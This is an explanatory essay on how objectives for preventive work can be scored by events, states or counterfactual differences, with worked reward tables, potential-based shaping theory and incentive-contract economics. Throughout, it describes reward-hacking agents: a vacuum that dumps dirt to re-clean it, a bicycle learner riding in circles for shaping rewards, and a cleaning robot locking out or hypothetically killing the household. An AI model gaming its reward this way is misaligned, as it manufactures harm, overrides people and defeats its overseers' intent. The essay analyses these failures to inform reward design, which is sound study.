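# Scoring harm-free conditions or scoring rescues: how objectives treat prevention

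## Two ways to score the same work

People who pay for work that prevents harm such as fires, tooth decay, computer failures or epidemics, or who train a machine to do it, need a way to measure how well it has gone. They can measure the condition of the world, such as the number of days without a fire, or count visible repairs, such as fires put out. The choice may hardly matter for a fire crew that can only answer alarms, but it matters once the crew can affect how many fires start. If the score is the number of fires put out, the crew gets no credit for preventing a fire but does get credit for putting out one it lit itself.

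In *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Norvig (1995) give a simple example of the problem when they ask how to judge a machine that vacuums a dirty floor. They first suggest a plausible measure, the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. In a footnote, they warn that you often get what you ask for, and that some clever machine will bring in a load of dirt each morning, clean it up quickly and earn a good score. They write that you really want to measure how clean the floor is, but that this is "more difficult than just weighing the dirt cleaned up".

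The footnote gives an objection to counting repairs and a drawback of the alternative. Anyone can weigh a bag of dirt at the end of the shift, but measuring how clean a floor is requires deciding which parts to inspect, how often, and how much dust counts as dirt. The floor's condition also depends on people other than the cleaner, such as those who walk across it in muddy shoes.

In a later edition of *Intelligent Agents*, the robot no longer has to fetch dirt from outside. It dumps the dirt it has collected on the floor and cleans it up again. The replacement score awards one point for each clean square at each time step. The textbook's standard floor has two squares, and the robot's life lasts 1,000 steps. Suppose that both squares start dirty and that the robot can tip dirt back out, which the standard robot cannot. If the score counts cleanings, a robot that cleans both squares and stops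 earns 2, while one that keeps tipping dirt out and cleaning it up earns about 500. Under the replacement score, the robot that stops earns nearly 2,000 and the tipping robot earns about 1,500, because one of its squares is dirty half the time.

The later edition also raises a problem with scoring average cleanliness. A robot that does mediocre work all day can get the same score as one that cleans energetically but takes long breaks. Unfortunately, the passage drops the earlier remark that cleanliness is hard to determine. That difficulty is a good reason why people still weigh dirt.

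Counting repairs can be reasonable when an agent can neither cause nor prevent the damage it repairs. In an exercise at the end of the 1995 chapter, Russell and Norvig themselves award 100 points for each piece of dirt vacuumed up, minus one point per action and minus 1,000 if the robot switches itself off away from home. That robot can only move forward, turn, suck and switch off. Because it cannot make dirt or stop dirt from arriving, it cannot raise its score by creating messes or neglecting prevention.

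### Agents, objectives, rewards and proxies

Russell and Norvig define an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, such as hands, wheels or outputs. The definition covers people, software and robots, and it extends easily to a fire brigade or a government.

An objective is the standard of success somebody sets for an agent over the whole period that counts. Russell and Norvig call it a performance measure and insist that an outside authority impose it, because an agent that grades itself may delude itself. A reward is the number the agent receives along the way, and a learning agent adjusts its behaviour to get more of it. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), an early study of how to reward many learning programs that work side by side, distinguishes the two by time. The reward reflects the system at one moment, so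 somebody can potentially observe it, while the agent's ultimate goal can depend on the full history. Fees, bonuses and votes serve a similar purpose among people. "Score" can refer to all of these, and to metrics that managers track without attaching money to them.

A proxy is what someone measures in place of the quantity that matters. The weight of dirt in the bag is a proxy for a clean floor. A dust sensor's reading is also a proxy, and a robot can exploit it too, by parking on top of the sensor. Scoring the condition of the world therefore still relies on a proxy, though it may be a better one.

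### Event-based, state-based and difference-based scores

An event-based score counts visible acts that remedy harm. A state-based score depends on the state of the world. A difference-based score depends on the gap between what happened and a baseline, which is an estimate of what would have happened without the agent.

| Score | Fire brigade | Dentist |
|---|---|---|
| Event-based | Fires put out | Fillings done |
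| State-based | Days without a fire | Patients free of decay |
| Difference-based | Fewer fires than the district would otherwise have had | Less decay than the same patients would otherwise have had |

Suppose a district normally has 20 fires a year, no two on the same day. The brigade spends the winter checking old wiring, and there are only 8 fires the next year. The number of fires put out falls from 20 to 8, so a brigade paid per fire loses 60% of its income because its prevention worked. The number of days without a fire rises from 345 to 357. The difference-based score, measured against a baseline of 20, is 12 fires avoided.

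If the wiring checks did nothing and a wet summer explains the whole drop, the state-based score is still 357 days, and the brigade gets a bonus for a drop it didn't cause. The difference-based score should be zero, but it will be zero only if the baseline accounts for the weather.

Researchers who train several learning programs as a team write the difference-based score as

D<sub>i</sub>(z) = G(z) − G(z<sub>−i</sub>)

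Here z is the situation, including what every agent did, and G(z) is the reward for the team as a whole. G(z<sub>−i</sub>) is the reward the team would have had without agent i. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) explains that an agent gets a positive number if its action left things better than they would have been, and a negative number if it made them worse. An agent that contributed little gets a small reward, whatever its teammates achieved. The version in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* subtracts a "clamped" term, which removes some of the noise from the other agents, so each agent's reward more clearly reflects the effect of its own action.

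The second term is difficult because nobody ever observes it. Designers can calculate it directly in some settings and have to estimate it in others, according to *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems* (2019). For example, they can rerun a simulation with one team member missing, but they can't rerun a town's year without its fire brigade.

The scorer also has to define "without the agent." *Counterfactual harm* (2022) compares the outcome with what would have followed had the agent taken some default action, and separates the difference into harm and benefit. Harm is the expected amount by which the default would have left the person better off, and benefit is the expected amount by which it would have left them worse off. The ordinary difference in expected value is benefit minus harm, so it can hide large harms. A treatment that saves ten patients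 and kills none has the same net effect as one that saves thirty and kills twenty. The score also depends on the baseline. A firefighter who sets a house on fire and then rescues the people inside scores zero at best if the baseline is a day he stayed home, but scores well if it is the house already burning with nobody to help.

Even with the right baseline, small choices in the formula change what the agent does. *Operationalizing Counterfactual Metrics* (2023) considers an agent that chooses which patients to treat. The agent scores highest by treating only the type of patient who gains most if the score is the average improvement among those treated, but by treating everyone who would gain if the score is the total improvement. Both scores are difference-based and assume an accurate estimate of how each patient would have fared untreated.

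### Neglected prevention and manufactured harm

One risk of giving an agent credit for repairs is that it will neglect prevention. Checking wiring takes a fire crew hours, and nobody counts the fires this prevents, so the crew spends the time on other work. It may do this without any bad intent, and may never notice that it has made a choice. Similarly, a learning program has no basis for learning to prevent a harm if doing so never raises its reward.

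In Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025), the economist Alex Tabarrok gives the example of pandemic planning in the UK. The country's public inquiry into Covid-19 found that planners had concentrated on coping with the impact of a disease rather than on stopping its spread. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when the pandemic began, testified to the same effect. Tabarrok attributes this to politicians gaining more from handling emergencies than from avoiding them. The inquiry's finding is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it, because officials who believed that nobody could stop a pandemic would have written similar plans.

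Manufactured harm is harm that an agent creates, or lets arise, in order to be rewarded for repairing it. Besides a badly chosen score, this requires that the agent can bring the harm about, that the reward for the repair exceeds what the agent loses by causing and repairing the harm, and that the agent has a fair chance of not being caught. Russell and Norvig's dirt-carrying robot easily meets these conditions because dirt is readily available, cleaning is quick, and the scale does not register where the dirt came from. "In order to" need not imply malice, or even a plan. For a learning program, it can mean only that tipping out dirt led to more reward and so became more frequent.

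Letting harm happen can be a case of either neglecting prevention or manufacturing harm. A fire crew that never thinks of inspecting a house neglects prevention. A crew that sees a frayed cable, says nothing and waits for the call-out fee has manufactured a harm, even though it didn't start the fire. The two crews' records would look identical, each showing a fire and a prompt response.

The two problems still need different remedies. A town that catches and dismisses arsonists in its fire brigade has dealt with manufactured harm, but its wiring inspections still bring in no more money than before. Paying for days without a fire would address both problems in theory. It would also give the brigade a reason to leave small fires out of its records or to forbid people to cook. Forbidding cooking is a case of interference, in which the agent blocks other people's ordinary activity because it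 would worsen the agent's score.

### Two meanings of "prevention paradox"

In 1981, the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose used heart disease as his main example of the prevention paradox, in which a preventive measure brings a large benefit to a population but offers little to each person who takes part. Suppose that less salt in bread lowers everyone's yearly risk of a heart attack from 20 in 10,000 to 19 in 10,000. In a country of 50 million people, that spares 5,000 people a heart attack each year, but each person's yearly risk falls by only 1 in 10,000. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* (2026) argues that, as a result, such a measure can seem unrewarding to the people who take part and may have weak public support. Treating the few people at high risk attracts more enthusiasm because each of them stands to gain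 more.

The popular meaning of "prevention paradox" is instead that successful prevention removes the evidence that it was needed, so people conclude afterwards that the danger was never serious. This is also called the preparedness paradox or, in Tabarrok's version, the prophet's paradox. The virologist Christian Drosten used "prevention paradox" in this sense in an April 2020 interview, which the health news site CodeBlue quoted. He said Germans could see that their hospitals were coping and did not understand why their shops had to shut.

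*Mechanics of pandemics* (2026) explains why personal experience misleads people about prevention. When a disease often puts people in hospital and hospitals have few beds, control measures have to keep cases so low that most people don't know anyone who is ill. If one person in 10,000 is infected and cases are spread at random, somebody with 150 acquaintances has about a 1.5% chance of knowing an infected person. Misjudging the threat in this way can undo the measures' success, because the better a preventive strategy works, the more the public demands that it be relaxed before the threat has passed, according to *How social learning shapes the efficacy of preventative health behaviors* (2022).

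The two paradoxes can occur separately. Seat belts offer little benefit to each driver on each trip, as in Rose's paradox, but crashes still happen, and people can see from the injury figures that belts are needed. A dam that protects a single village greatly benefits every villager, so Rose's paradox does not apply, but after thirty years without a flood the villagers may wonder why they pay for it.

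Both meanings of "prevention paradox" apply to vaccination, which may help explain the confusion. Franzkowiak's *Präventionsparadox* (2026), in the glossary of Germany's federal public health institute, explains Rose's meaning, then notes a different use of the word for vaccines: as a disease becomes rare, people lose sight of it, and rare side effects seem worse than the illness. Other writers do not separate the two meanings. A 2020 health policy paper, *COVID-19 – An Opportunity to Redesign Health Policy Thinking*, observes that people undervalue prevention because its benefits are hidden, and calls this "a modern-day example of Rose’s prevention paradox". Rose's definition was about benefits that are thinly spread, which a large enough study can find, rather than hidden ones.

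From here on, "prevention paradox" has its popular meaning: success hides the need for the work that produced it. The paradox does not show that a precaution worked. A critic of Tabarrok's work on pandemics cited the 1980s warnings about ozone loss and skin cancer as exaggerated, and Tabarrok replied that the disaster did not happen partly because governments agreed, in the Montreal Protocol, to cut the chemicals responsible. That reply depends on knowing what those chemicals do to ozone. Without such knowledge, the absence of harm is equally good evidence that a precaution succeeded and that nobody needed it, and a seller of useless precautions can appeal to the paradox as readily as a good engineer.

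## What the mathematics of rewards shows

In an invented example, we can set the effect of a precaution in advance, so any difference in the reward a policy receives comes only from the scoring rule.

A floor is clean when a ten-day job begins. Each morning a leak dirties it if it is clean, unless the agent fixed a valve at the start. Fixing the valve costs 2 units of effort. Cleaning costs 1, and the agent normally cleans at noon. The scored day runs from morning to evening, so a floor that stays dirty until noon is clean for half the day. The agent can follow one of four policies:

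- Prevent: fix the valve, after which there is nothing to clean.
- Repair daily: leave the valve alone and clean the floor each noon.
- Do nothing: leave both the valve and the dirt alone. The leak only dirties a clean floor, so this policy leads to a single mess that lasts ten days.
- Repair and re-soil: clean each noon, make a second mess straight away at no cost, and clean that one in the evening.

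The table gives each policy's total over the ten days, after subtracting effort.

| Policy | 3 per mess cleaned | 4 per clean day | 3 per mess cleaned, minus 3 per mess the agent made | 3 per mess cleaned, minus 3 per mess from any source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | −2 | 38 | −2 | −2 |
| Repair daily | 20 | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Repair and re-soil | 40 | −20 | 10 | −20 |

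When the reward for each cleaned mess is 3, daily repair adds 30 to the score and its effort subtracts 10. Re-soiling doubles both figures. Prevention leaves nothing to clean, so it scores −2, below the 0 for doing nothing, whether a cleaned mess is worth 1 or 100.

A reward of 4 per clean day reverses the order. Prevention earns the full 40, minus 2 for the valve, for a net of 38. Daily repair earns 20 for ten half-days, minus 10 for the repairs, for a net of 10. The re-soiling agent does twice as much work but earns no reward, because the floor is never clean during scored hours.

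This state-based score doesn't always favour prevention. If fixing the valve took 35 off the score, prevention would score 5 and daily repair 10, so an employer who really values a clean day at 4 should want the agent to clean daily instead. If each clean day scored only 1, daily repair would score −5, and an agent that could not reach the valve would leave the dirt. The example also assumes that the employer can watch the floor all day, so it leaves out the noise and hidden effort that real employers face.

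### Charging for messes

An employer who finds out about the re-soiling will probably want to fine it. If the agent still earns 3 for each mess cleaned but loses 3 for each mess it made itself, re-soiling drops from 40 to 10, below daily repair at 20. The fine has to exceed 2, the profit on each extra mess. With a fine of 3, the employer must also catch more than two in three of the agent's own messes. If the employer catches only half, re-soiling scores 25 and is again the best policy.

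Prevention still ranks last, because the agent earns as much reward from the leak's messes as before. Under this rule, an agent that leaves the valve alone has not made a mess, even if it knew from the start what the leak would cause.

The employer could instead subtract 3 for every mess, without investigating its source. Prevention then scores highest, at −2, compared with −3 for doing nothing and −10 for daily repair. But an agent that has missed its chance to fix the valve does better by leaving the dirt in place. Each time it cleans, it gains 3 and then loses 3 when the leak returns the next morning, so its net loss is the effort of cleaning. If it leaves the first mess alone, it loses 3 once and incurs no further penalty.

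Prevention no longer leads once a fifth policy is included, in which the agent leaves the floor dirty for nine days and cleans it once, at noon on the tenth. The agent loses 3 on the first morning, regains 3 when it cleans and loses 1 for cleaning, for a total of −1. If clean days earned 4 each, the same policy would score only 1, against 38 for prevention.

### Potential-based payments

The rule that penalises every mess belongs to a family of rewards and penalties that Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) analysed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They asked when a designer can add rewards as hints to a learning agent without changing which behaviour is best. They worked with Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves from state to state and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action taken.

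The designer first attaches a fixed value Φ(s), called a potential, to every state s. An agent that moves from state s to state s′ then receives

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of its ordinary reward. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less: a reward one step away counts γ times as much as one now. For the floor, take γ = 1, a clean floor worth 3 and a dirty floor worth 0. The agent receives 3 whenever the floor goes from dirty to clean and loses 3 whenever it goes from clean to dirty, which is exactly the rule in the table's last column. A round trip from clean to dirty and back pays

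[Φ(dirty) − Φ(clean)] + [Φ(clean) − Φ(dirty)] = 0.

The same cancellation happens on longer paths. Each state between the start and the end is added once and subtracted once, so only the terms for the two ends remain. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, give the total over T steps as γ<sup>T</sup>Φ(end) − Φ(start). They compare it to potential energy in physics, where the energy needed to move between two points depends on their positions and not on the route.

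With γ below 1, the rewards for a round trip that starts on a clean floor no longer add up to zero. If γ is 0.9, dirtying the floor gives a reward of −3 and cleaning it at the next step gives 2.7, which is 2.43 after discounting, so the loop totals −0.57. An agent that keeps the floor clean for those two steps also gets −0.57, because staying in a state valued at 3 gives −0.3 per step before discounting, so these rewards still give the agent no reason to go round the loop.

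Ng and colleagues proved that adding F to the rewards of any such process leaves the set of best policies unchanged. When the task goes on forever, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, this follows because the term for the end state shrinks to zero, so every policy's total changes by the same amount, −Φ(start). In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) adds that nearly best policies also stay nearly best, because the gap between any two policies does not change.

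They also proved a converse: apart from rescaling all the rewards, any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy come out best in some environment. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns that this doesn't rule out all other additions. A designer who accepts further conditions has more choice, and can for example give bonuses freely in a task that ends, provided the agent gives back the whole of each one before then. Still, knowing something about the environment may not be enough to allow other additions. Jenner and colleagues consider a designer who knows that a robot moves on a grid and can't jump across it, and is unsure only about where the walls are. Even then, potential-based rewards are the only additions certain to leave the best policies unchanged.

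A bonus for each cleaned mess, with no charge for new dirt, fails the test. For a bonus of 3 to pass, a clean floor would have to be worth 3 more than a dirty one when the agent cleans, but the same as a dirty one when the floor gets dirty, and both cannot be true. In the leaking floor environment, such a bonus can make prevention score lower than repair. If the employer pays 4 per clean day and adds 3 per cleaned mess, prevention still scores 38, while daily repair and re-soiling both rise to 40. Any bonus above 2.80 puts daily repair ahead of the valve, even though the employer still pays for clean days and may believe that this is enough to favor prevention.

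### The bicycle that rode in circles

In the best-known case of such a loop, described in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to keep a bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. Since a beginner almost never reaches the goal by accident, they added a reward for riding towards it, but no penalty for riding away. The program learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It collected the reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing while heading away.

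In Klassen's example, an agent loses 1 point for each step and gains 100 for reaching the goal, and the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. The agent now gains 2 points for a step forward and loses 1 for a step back, so it gains 1 from the pair. Without discounting, an agent that goes back and forth for long enough will gain more than any fixed reward for reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each step in the wrong direction, the agent loses 2 points from the pair, just as it did before the designer added any reward.

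Ng and colleagues traced several well-known "bugs" of this kind to added rewards that no potential could produce. In the bicycle example, the added rewards lacked a penalty for riding away from the goal. The loop can cause trouble even if each reward in it looks sensible, and a penalty for riding in circles would stop only that behavior, since the agent could zigzag instead. Bahrpeyma notes that single steps around a loop may still earn added reward under a potential-based rule. The rule prevents a net gain from the loop as a whole.

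The diagnosis carries over to the cleaner, but the bicycle agent also had a reward for reaching the goal, so it still had a reason to ride once circling no longer earned reward. The agent in the last column of the table has no other reward, so without the loops only effort is left.

### Why the base reward has to value the state

Without shaping rewards, the four policies would score −2, −10, 0 and −20, so doing nothing would be best. According to the theorem, potential-based shaping rewards should not change that, yet prevention beats doing nothing by one point in the table.

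The discrepancy comes from stopping after ten days. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that the potential of the state where a task ends can change which policy is best. In its example, an agent chooses between two final states. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the second has no reward and a potential of 1,000. Without discounting, the agent compares 110 with 1,000 and chooses the state with no reward. Setting the potential to zero wherever the task stops fixes this. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) explains that each step takes back the potential that the previous step added, but no step follows the last one to take back its potential.

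In the floor example, the correction subtracts 3 from every policy that ends with a clean floor and nothing from the one that ends with a dirty floor. The scores become −5 for prevention, −13 for daily repair, −3 for doing nothing and −23 for re-soiling. Doing nothing again ranks first, ahead of prevention by exactly the effort of fixing the valve. Prevention had won by one point because this 3 was not subtracted, which in effect rewarded having a clean floor on the last evening. Cleaning once on day ten succeeded for the same reason. The rule gave lasting value to the floor's condition at only one moment, and a single cleaning was the way to get that value with the least effort.

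Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner receiving these shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with the potentials built into its estimates of how good each action is. The rewards therefore work like a first guess, which can steer the learner towards promising actions before experience corrects it, but they don't give the learner a new goal. Bahrpeyma cautions that the equivalence is exact for simple learners that keep a table of estimates and doesn't carry over automatically to neural networks. Müller and Kudenko found that adding a constant to every potential, which should make no difference in theory, measurably improves learning in such networks. The theorem establishes which policy is best, but it doesn't guarantee that a given learner will find it.

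This makes potentials a useful supplement to a state-based score, because the benefits of prevention arrive late. When each clean day earns 4 points, fixing the valve loses 2 points at once and earns 40 over ten days, so a learner may need many attempts to connect the repair with the later reward. Klassen suggests setting each state's potential close to the best total still obtainable from it. At the start of the job, that total is 38. If the agent leaves the valve alone, it falls to 10, so the agent would immediately lose 28 points. If the agent fixes the valve, it rises to 40, which exactly offsets the 2 points lost on the repair. However, somebody has to estimate in advance what prevention is worth. A bad estimate may slow the learner down, but it will not change which policy is best.

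None of this works without a base reward for the floor's condition. With a base of 4 per clean day and the potential set to zero at the end, the totals are 35, 7, −3 and −23, each 3 lower than before and in the same order. *HarnessMDP* (2026), which presents a method for training a controller that manages the software around a language model, proves the same invariance for tasks of fixed length. Its experiments leave out the hints by setting every potential to zero, so the controller earns its reward only from the quality of the finished task.

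### The house with nobody in it

Rewarding clean days favours fixing the valve partly because the table includes no other way to prevent a mess. In a house with a family, the agent could also keep people and pets out, which is the surest way to keep the house clean. Suppose the agent has fixed the valve, but a child treads mud across the floor at noon each day and the agent cleans it up in the evening. Over ten days the agent earns 20 for the clean mornings, minus 12 for the effort of fixing the valve and cleaning, for a total of 8. If it can lock the child out for an effort of 1, it earns 40 minus 3 for effort, for a total of 37.

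Here the agent removes the person who makes the mess. Where the score counts harm to people, the agent can also remove the people who would be harmed. A dentist can prevent all decay by pulling out all of a patient's teeth, and a town without residents has no illness or burglaries. Counting repairs does not create this particular incentive, because a dentist who is paid for each filling needs patients with teeth.

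Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, raises the objection against a proposal by reinforcement-learning researchers, who imagined a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness. They supposed that it would have to acquire perception, memory, language and even social skills, such as getting young children to make less mess. Glukhov replies that the same reward could lead to a robot that destroys the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents, which would keep the kitchen clean permanently with little effort. His example is a thought experiment and gives no evidence of how likely a trained robot is to do this, but it shows that the reward alone doesn't rule it out. A more capable robot would also have more such ways to keep the kitchen clean.

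Moral philosophers met the same problem decades earlier in negative utilitarianism, the theory that our only duty is to minimise suffering. The theory seems to imply that if someone could painlessly kill every being able to suffer, doing so would be right, because nobody would be left to suffer. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, traces the objection to Ingemar Hedenius, who made it in Swedish in 1955 against his own view, and to R. N. Smart, who made it in English in 1958. The objection applies even to a near-perfect world, because occasional mild, brief suffering is still more suffering than an empty planet would contain.

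Scoring goods as well as harms can get the child let in, but only if the goods are given enough weight. If the employer adds 3 for each day the child is free to move around the house, letting the child in scores 38 and locking the door scores 37. If it adds only 2, the scores are 28 and 37, and the child stays outside. Letting the child in scores higher only when the daily value is above 2.90. Anything left out of the scoring, such as the dog, has no effect on the result.

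Setting such numbers is harder for whole lives. Knutsson cites two experts, the economist F. Bailey Norwood and the animal-welfare specialist Sara Shields, who rated the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. For chickens raised for meat, Norwood gave 3 and Shields gave −8. Whether adding more of these birds raises or lowers a world's score depends on which rating is used. If the total for all beings is below zero, an empty world still scores higher, even though the score counts everything good in their lives.

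A score that also counts positive well-being doesn't protect any particular individual either. Traditional utilitarianism adds up well-being and subtracts suffering, so it gives no reason to empty a happy world, but it could justify painlessly killing everyone and replacing them with slightly happier beings. In the house example, the agent could replace the child with a tidier one who enjoyed the house just as much. Knutsson concludes that such arguments are at least as strong against traditional utilitarianism as against negative utilitarianism. He isn't neutral, since he finds it appealing to give positive well-being no weight and doubts that it exists. But the replacement problem doesn't depend on those views, because it arises whenever a score adds up good without regard to who has it.

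Another option is to change what counts as harm. *Exit Duty Generator* (Häyry, 2023) bases a revised negative utilitarianism on needs instead of pleasure and pain, to avoid a duty to end all sentient life. If staying alive is among the needs, a painless killing is a harm and lowers the score. This change would answer Smart's case more directly than adding goods does. It may not help if the population dies out because nobody has children, since people who never exist have no needs to frustrate.

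Another reply is that killing everyone would be a poor way to reduce suffering in practice, and Knutsson lists several reasons. If only humans died, there would be room for more wild animals, many of which suffer, and nobody would be left to help them. If all sentient life on Earth died, beings that suffer could evolve again. These points may well be correct, but they make people's safety depend on facts about ecology and evolution, and an agent that found a way around those facts would have no reason left to hold back.

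Limits on means don't depend on such facts. The designer can forbid certain acts, such as killing people or locking them out, however much they would raise the score. This deals with the worst cases more reliably than a careful choice of weights. Glukhov insists that the robot must have the limits beforehand, because it can't learn by trial and error that killing is wrong. He adds that someone must recheck them whenever the household gets a new kind of utensil, a parakeet or a toddler. Rechecking seems too strong a requirement for a rule against killing, which should hold in any household, but it is more plausible for smaller matters, such as which objects the robot may throw away. If the limits are too tight, however, they will decide most of what the robot does and the reward will hardly matter.

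A limit rules out one policy and leaves the ranking of the others unchanged. An agent that may not lock the child out will consider the policy that scores next best, which might be hiding the child's boots. Some utilitarians suggest a firmer restriction for people. They say a person should adopt rules and habits of character that stop them from even considering mass killing, because people who calculate each case usually do worse. Knutsson replies that this changes how people decide, but not what the theory counts as right. If killing everyone had the best results, the theory would still count it as right, and for someone with enough power, such as a dictator, the best disposition might include being ready to do it.

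Milder ways of keeping people from making a mess are harder to rule out. The researchers who proposed the kitchen robot hoped it would encourage children to be tidier, and most parents would welcome that. A robot that nags children until they avoid the kitchen takes this further and ends up with a cleaner floor. The cleanliness score keeps rising as the robot pushes harder, so someone has to decide separately where encouragement should stop.

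## Why employers and voters end up paying for rescues

An employer who wants prevention and knows how a score can go wrong may still end up paying for rescues, because it can be hard to tell whether prevention is working. In the leaking floor example, there was a mess every morning, so a few days were enough to tell whether the agent had fixed the valve. But explosions, floods and fatal accidents are so rare that good and bad care can look the same for decades.

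### How little a clean record proves

Suppose care cuts a team's risk of an accident from 2% a year to 1%. A careful team has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without an accident (0.99<sup>10</sup>), and a careless team has an 82% chance (0.98<sup>10</sup>). If an employer starts out thinking a team is equally likely to be careful or careless, ten years without an accident should raise the probability that it is careful from 50% to only 53%. An accident during those years would be stronger evidence, lowering the probability to 34%. But if the employer dismissed every team that had an accident, about a third of the dismissed teams would be careful ones.

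The rule of three roughly estimates how long the employer would have to wait for better evidence. If an event never happens in n independent trials, the 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from zero to about 3/n. Ruling out a yearly risk of 2% therefore takes about 150 years without an accident. The approximation is good above 30 trials. For ten trials the exact limit is 26%, so ten accident-free years do not even rule out an accident every four years. A company with 150 similar sites could collect 150 years of experience in one year, but a year without accidents at any site would show only that the average risk is low, not which managers had earned a bonus.

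In these conditions, a state-based score, such as a bonus for each accident-free year, mostly rewards luck. If care costs the team $10,000 a year in extra effort and raises its chance of the bonus by one percentage point, the bonus has to be at least $1 million to make care worthwhile. A careless team would still collect it in 98 years out of 100. The employer could lower the basic wage to offset this, but then a careful team would lose $1 million through bad luck in one year out of 100, and few people would take such a job.

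Rescues are much easier to judge than prevention. Anyone who watches a crew carry somebody out of a burning building can see at once that the crew worked hard and succeeded. An employer who pays for what they can observe will therefore tend to pay for rescues, even if they would rather there had been no fire.

A clean record can also mislead the people who decide how much care to take. Benoît and Dubra (2007) argue in *The Problem of Prevention* that too little care often results from rational calculation, and one cause they identify is good experience with a poorly understood risk. For example, a manager who skimps on safety might think the resulting risk of an accident is equally likely to be 2% or 10% a year. After ten years without an accident, the manager should be 70% confident that the risk is 2%. If the true risk is 10%, about one such manager in three will still go ten years without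 an accident and, despite reasoning correctly, will conclude that the risk is probably 2%.

### Strong pay for the measurable task

An employer who can't judge prevention by its results might pay for the part of the job that is easy to measure and hope that workers do the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out when this backfires. In their model a worker divides effort between several tasks, and the employer pays a fixed wage plus a rate for measured performance. Take a mechanic who does repairs, which the employer can count, and prevention, which the employer can't measure at all. The best rate for repairs is then

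α = (B<sub>1</sub> − B<sub>2</sub>·C<sub>12</sub>/C<sub>22</sub>) / (1 + rσ²(C<sub>11</sub> − C<sub>12</sub>²/C<sub>22</sub>))

B<sub>1</sub> is the value to the employer of a little more repair, and B<sub>2</sub> is the value of a little more prevention. The C terms describe how the mechanic's cost of effort rises, and the ratio C<sub>12</sub>/C<sub>22</sub> is the amount of prevention the mechanic gives up for each extra unit of repair. The numerator is the value of extra repair minus the value of the prevention it displaces. The denominator lowers the rate if the mechanic dislikes risk (r) and the count of repairs is noisy (σ²), and it equals 1 if the count is perfect.

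Suppose the count is perfect, an hour of repair is worth $100, an hour of prevention is worth $150, and each extra hour of repair displaces half an hour of prevention. The best rate for repair is then $25 an hour, a quarter of what the repair is worth. If an hour of prevention is worth $200, the best rate is zero. Above $200 the formula gives a negative rate, but a mechanic who had to pay for each repair could leave some out of the log. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that when workers can freely lower their measured performance, the best incentive can be none, even for useful work that the employer can measure perfectly.

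This result depends on repairs displacing prevention. If repairs take nothing away from prevention, the best rate is the full $100. If they make prevention easier, perhaps because a mechanic who opens a broken pump learns which parts are about to fail in the others, the best rate is above $100.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider an extreme case in which the worker cares only about his total hours, not how he divides them. For a fixed wage, he works a certain number of hours and divides them as the employer asks. But if one task carries a bonus, however small, he spends all his hours on it. If the job is worthless without the neglected task, the best bonus is zero, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. Real mechanics wouldn't abandon all inspections for a tiny bonus, but the case may help explain why home remodelling contracts so rarely reward finishing on time, although delays are common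 and easy to prove. A deadline bonus would draw the builder away from courtesy and attention to detail. Commercial construction is more standardised, so buyers can check quality, and they do use deadline clauses. Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that such clauses may also be rare in remodelling because homeowners often change the design midway, which would void the deadline.

Applied to prevention, the model implies that a fixed wage is better than a bonus for repairs, provided mechanics will do some prevention without extra pay. An employer can also make prevention more attractive by restricting the work that competes with it, for example by keeping mechanics off call-outs on inspection days.

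An employer can also split the work between two people. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that, when two workers put in different amounts of effort, the employer should give one the tasks that are hardest to monitor and the other the easiest. A plant could put its inspectors on a salary and pay its repair crew by the job, so that the repair bonus no longer draws anyone away from inspections. But this part of the model leaves out manufactured harm. A repair crew paid by the job still gains from each breakdown, so it has no reason to warn the inspectors about a noisy pump.

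Ownership can also help. A worker on piece rates may wear out the employer's machine, but is less likely to do so if they own it and pay for the wear themselves. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentives. Franchisees have a stake in the restaurant's long-term value, so strong rewards for sales are less likely to make them neglect it. Ownership works less well when the asset's value depends heavily on chance. It would probably work badly for rare catastrophes, since a small contractor who goes bankrupt after an explosion leaves other people to pay for most of the damage.

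### Why managers do not notice the neglected work

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the employer knows how much prevention each hour of repair displaces, so would never set the repair bonus too high. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, explain why real managers often do not know this. They drew on more than a dozen case studies in industries from semiconductors to oil, and took their title from a remark by an engineer at a car company.

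In their model, a workplace's output depends on the time people spend working and on its capability, meaning how much each hour of work produces. Capability grows when people spend time on improvement, which includes maintenance and training, and declines when they don't. When output falls short of the target, managers can ask for more work or more improvement. More work raises output immediately, while improvement can take a few months to raise the yield of a simple machine and several years to pay off in product development.

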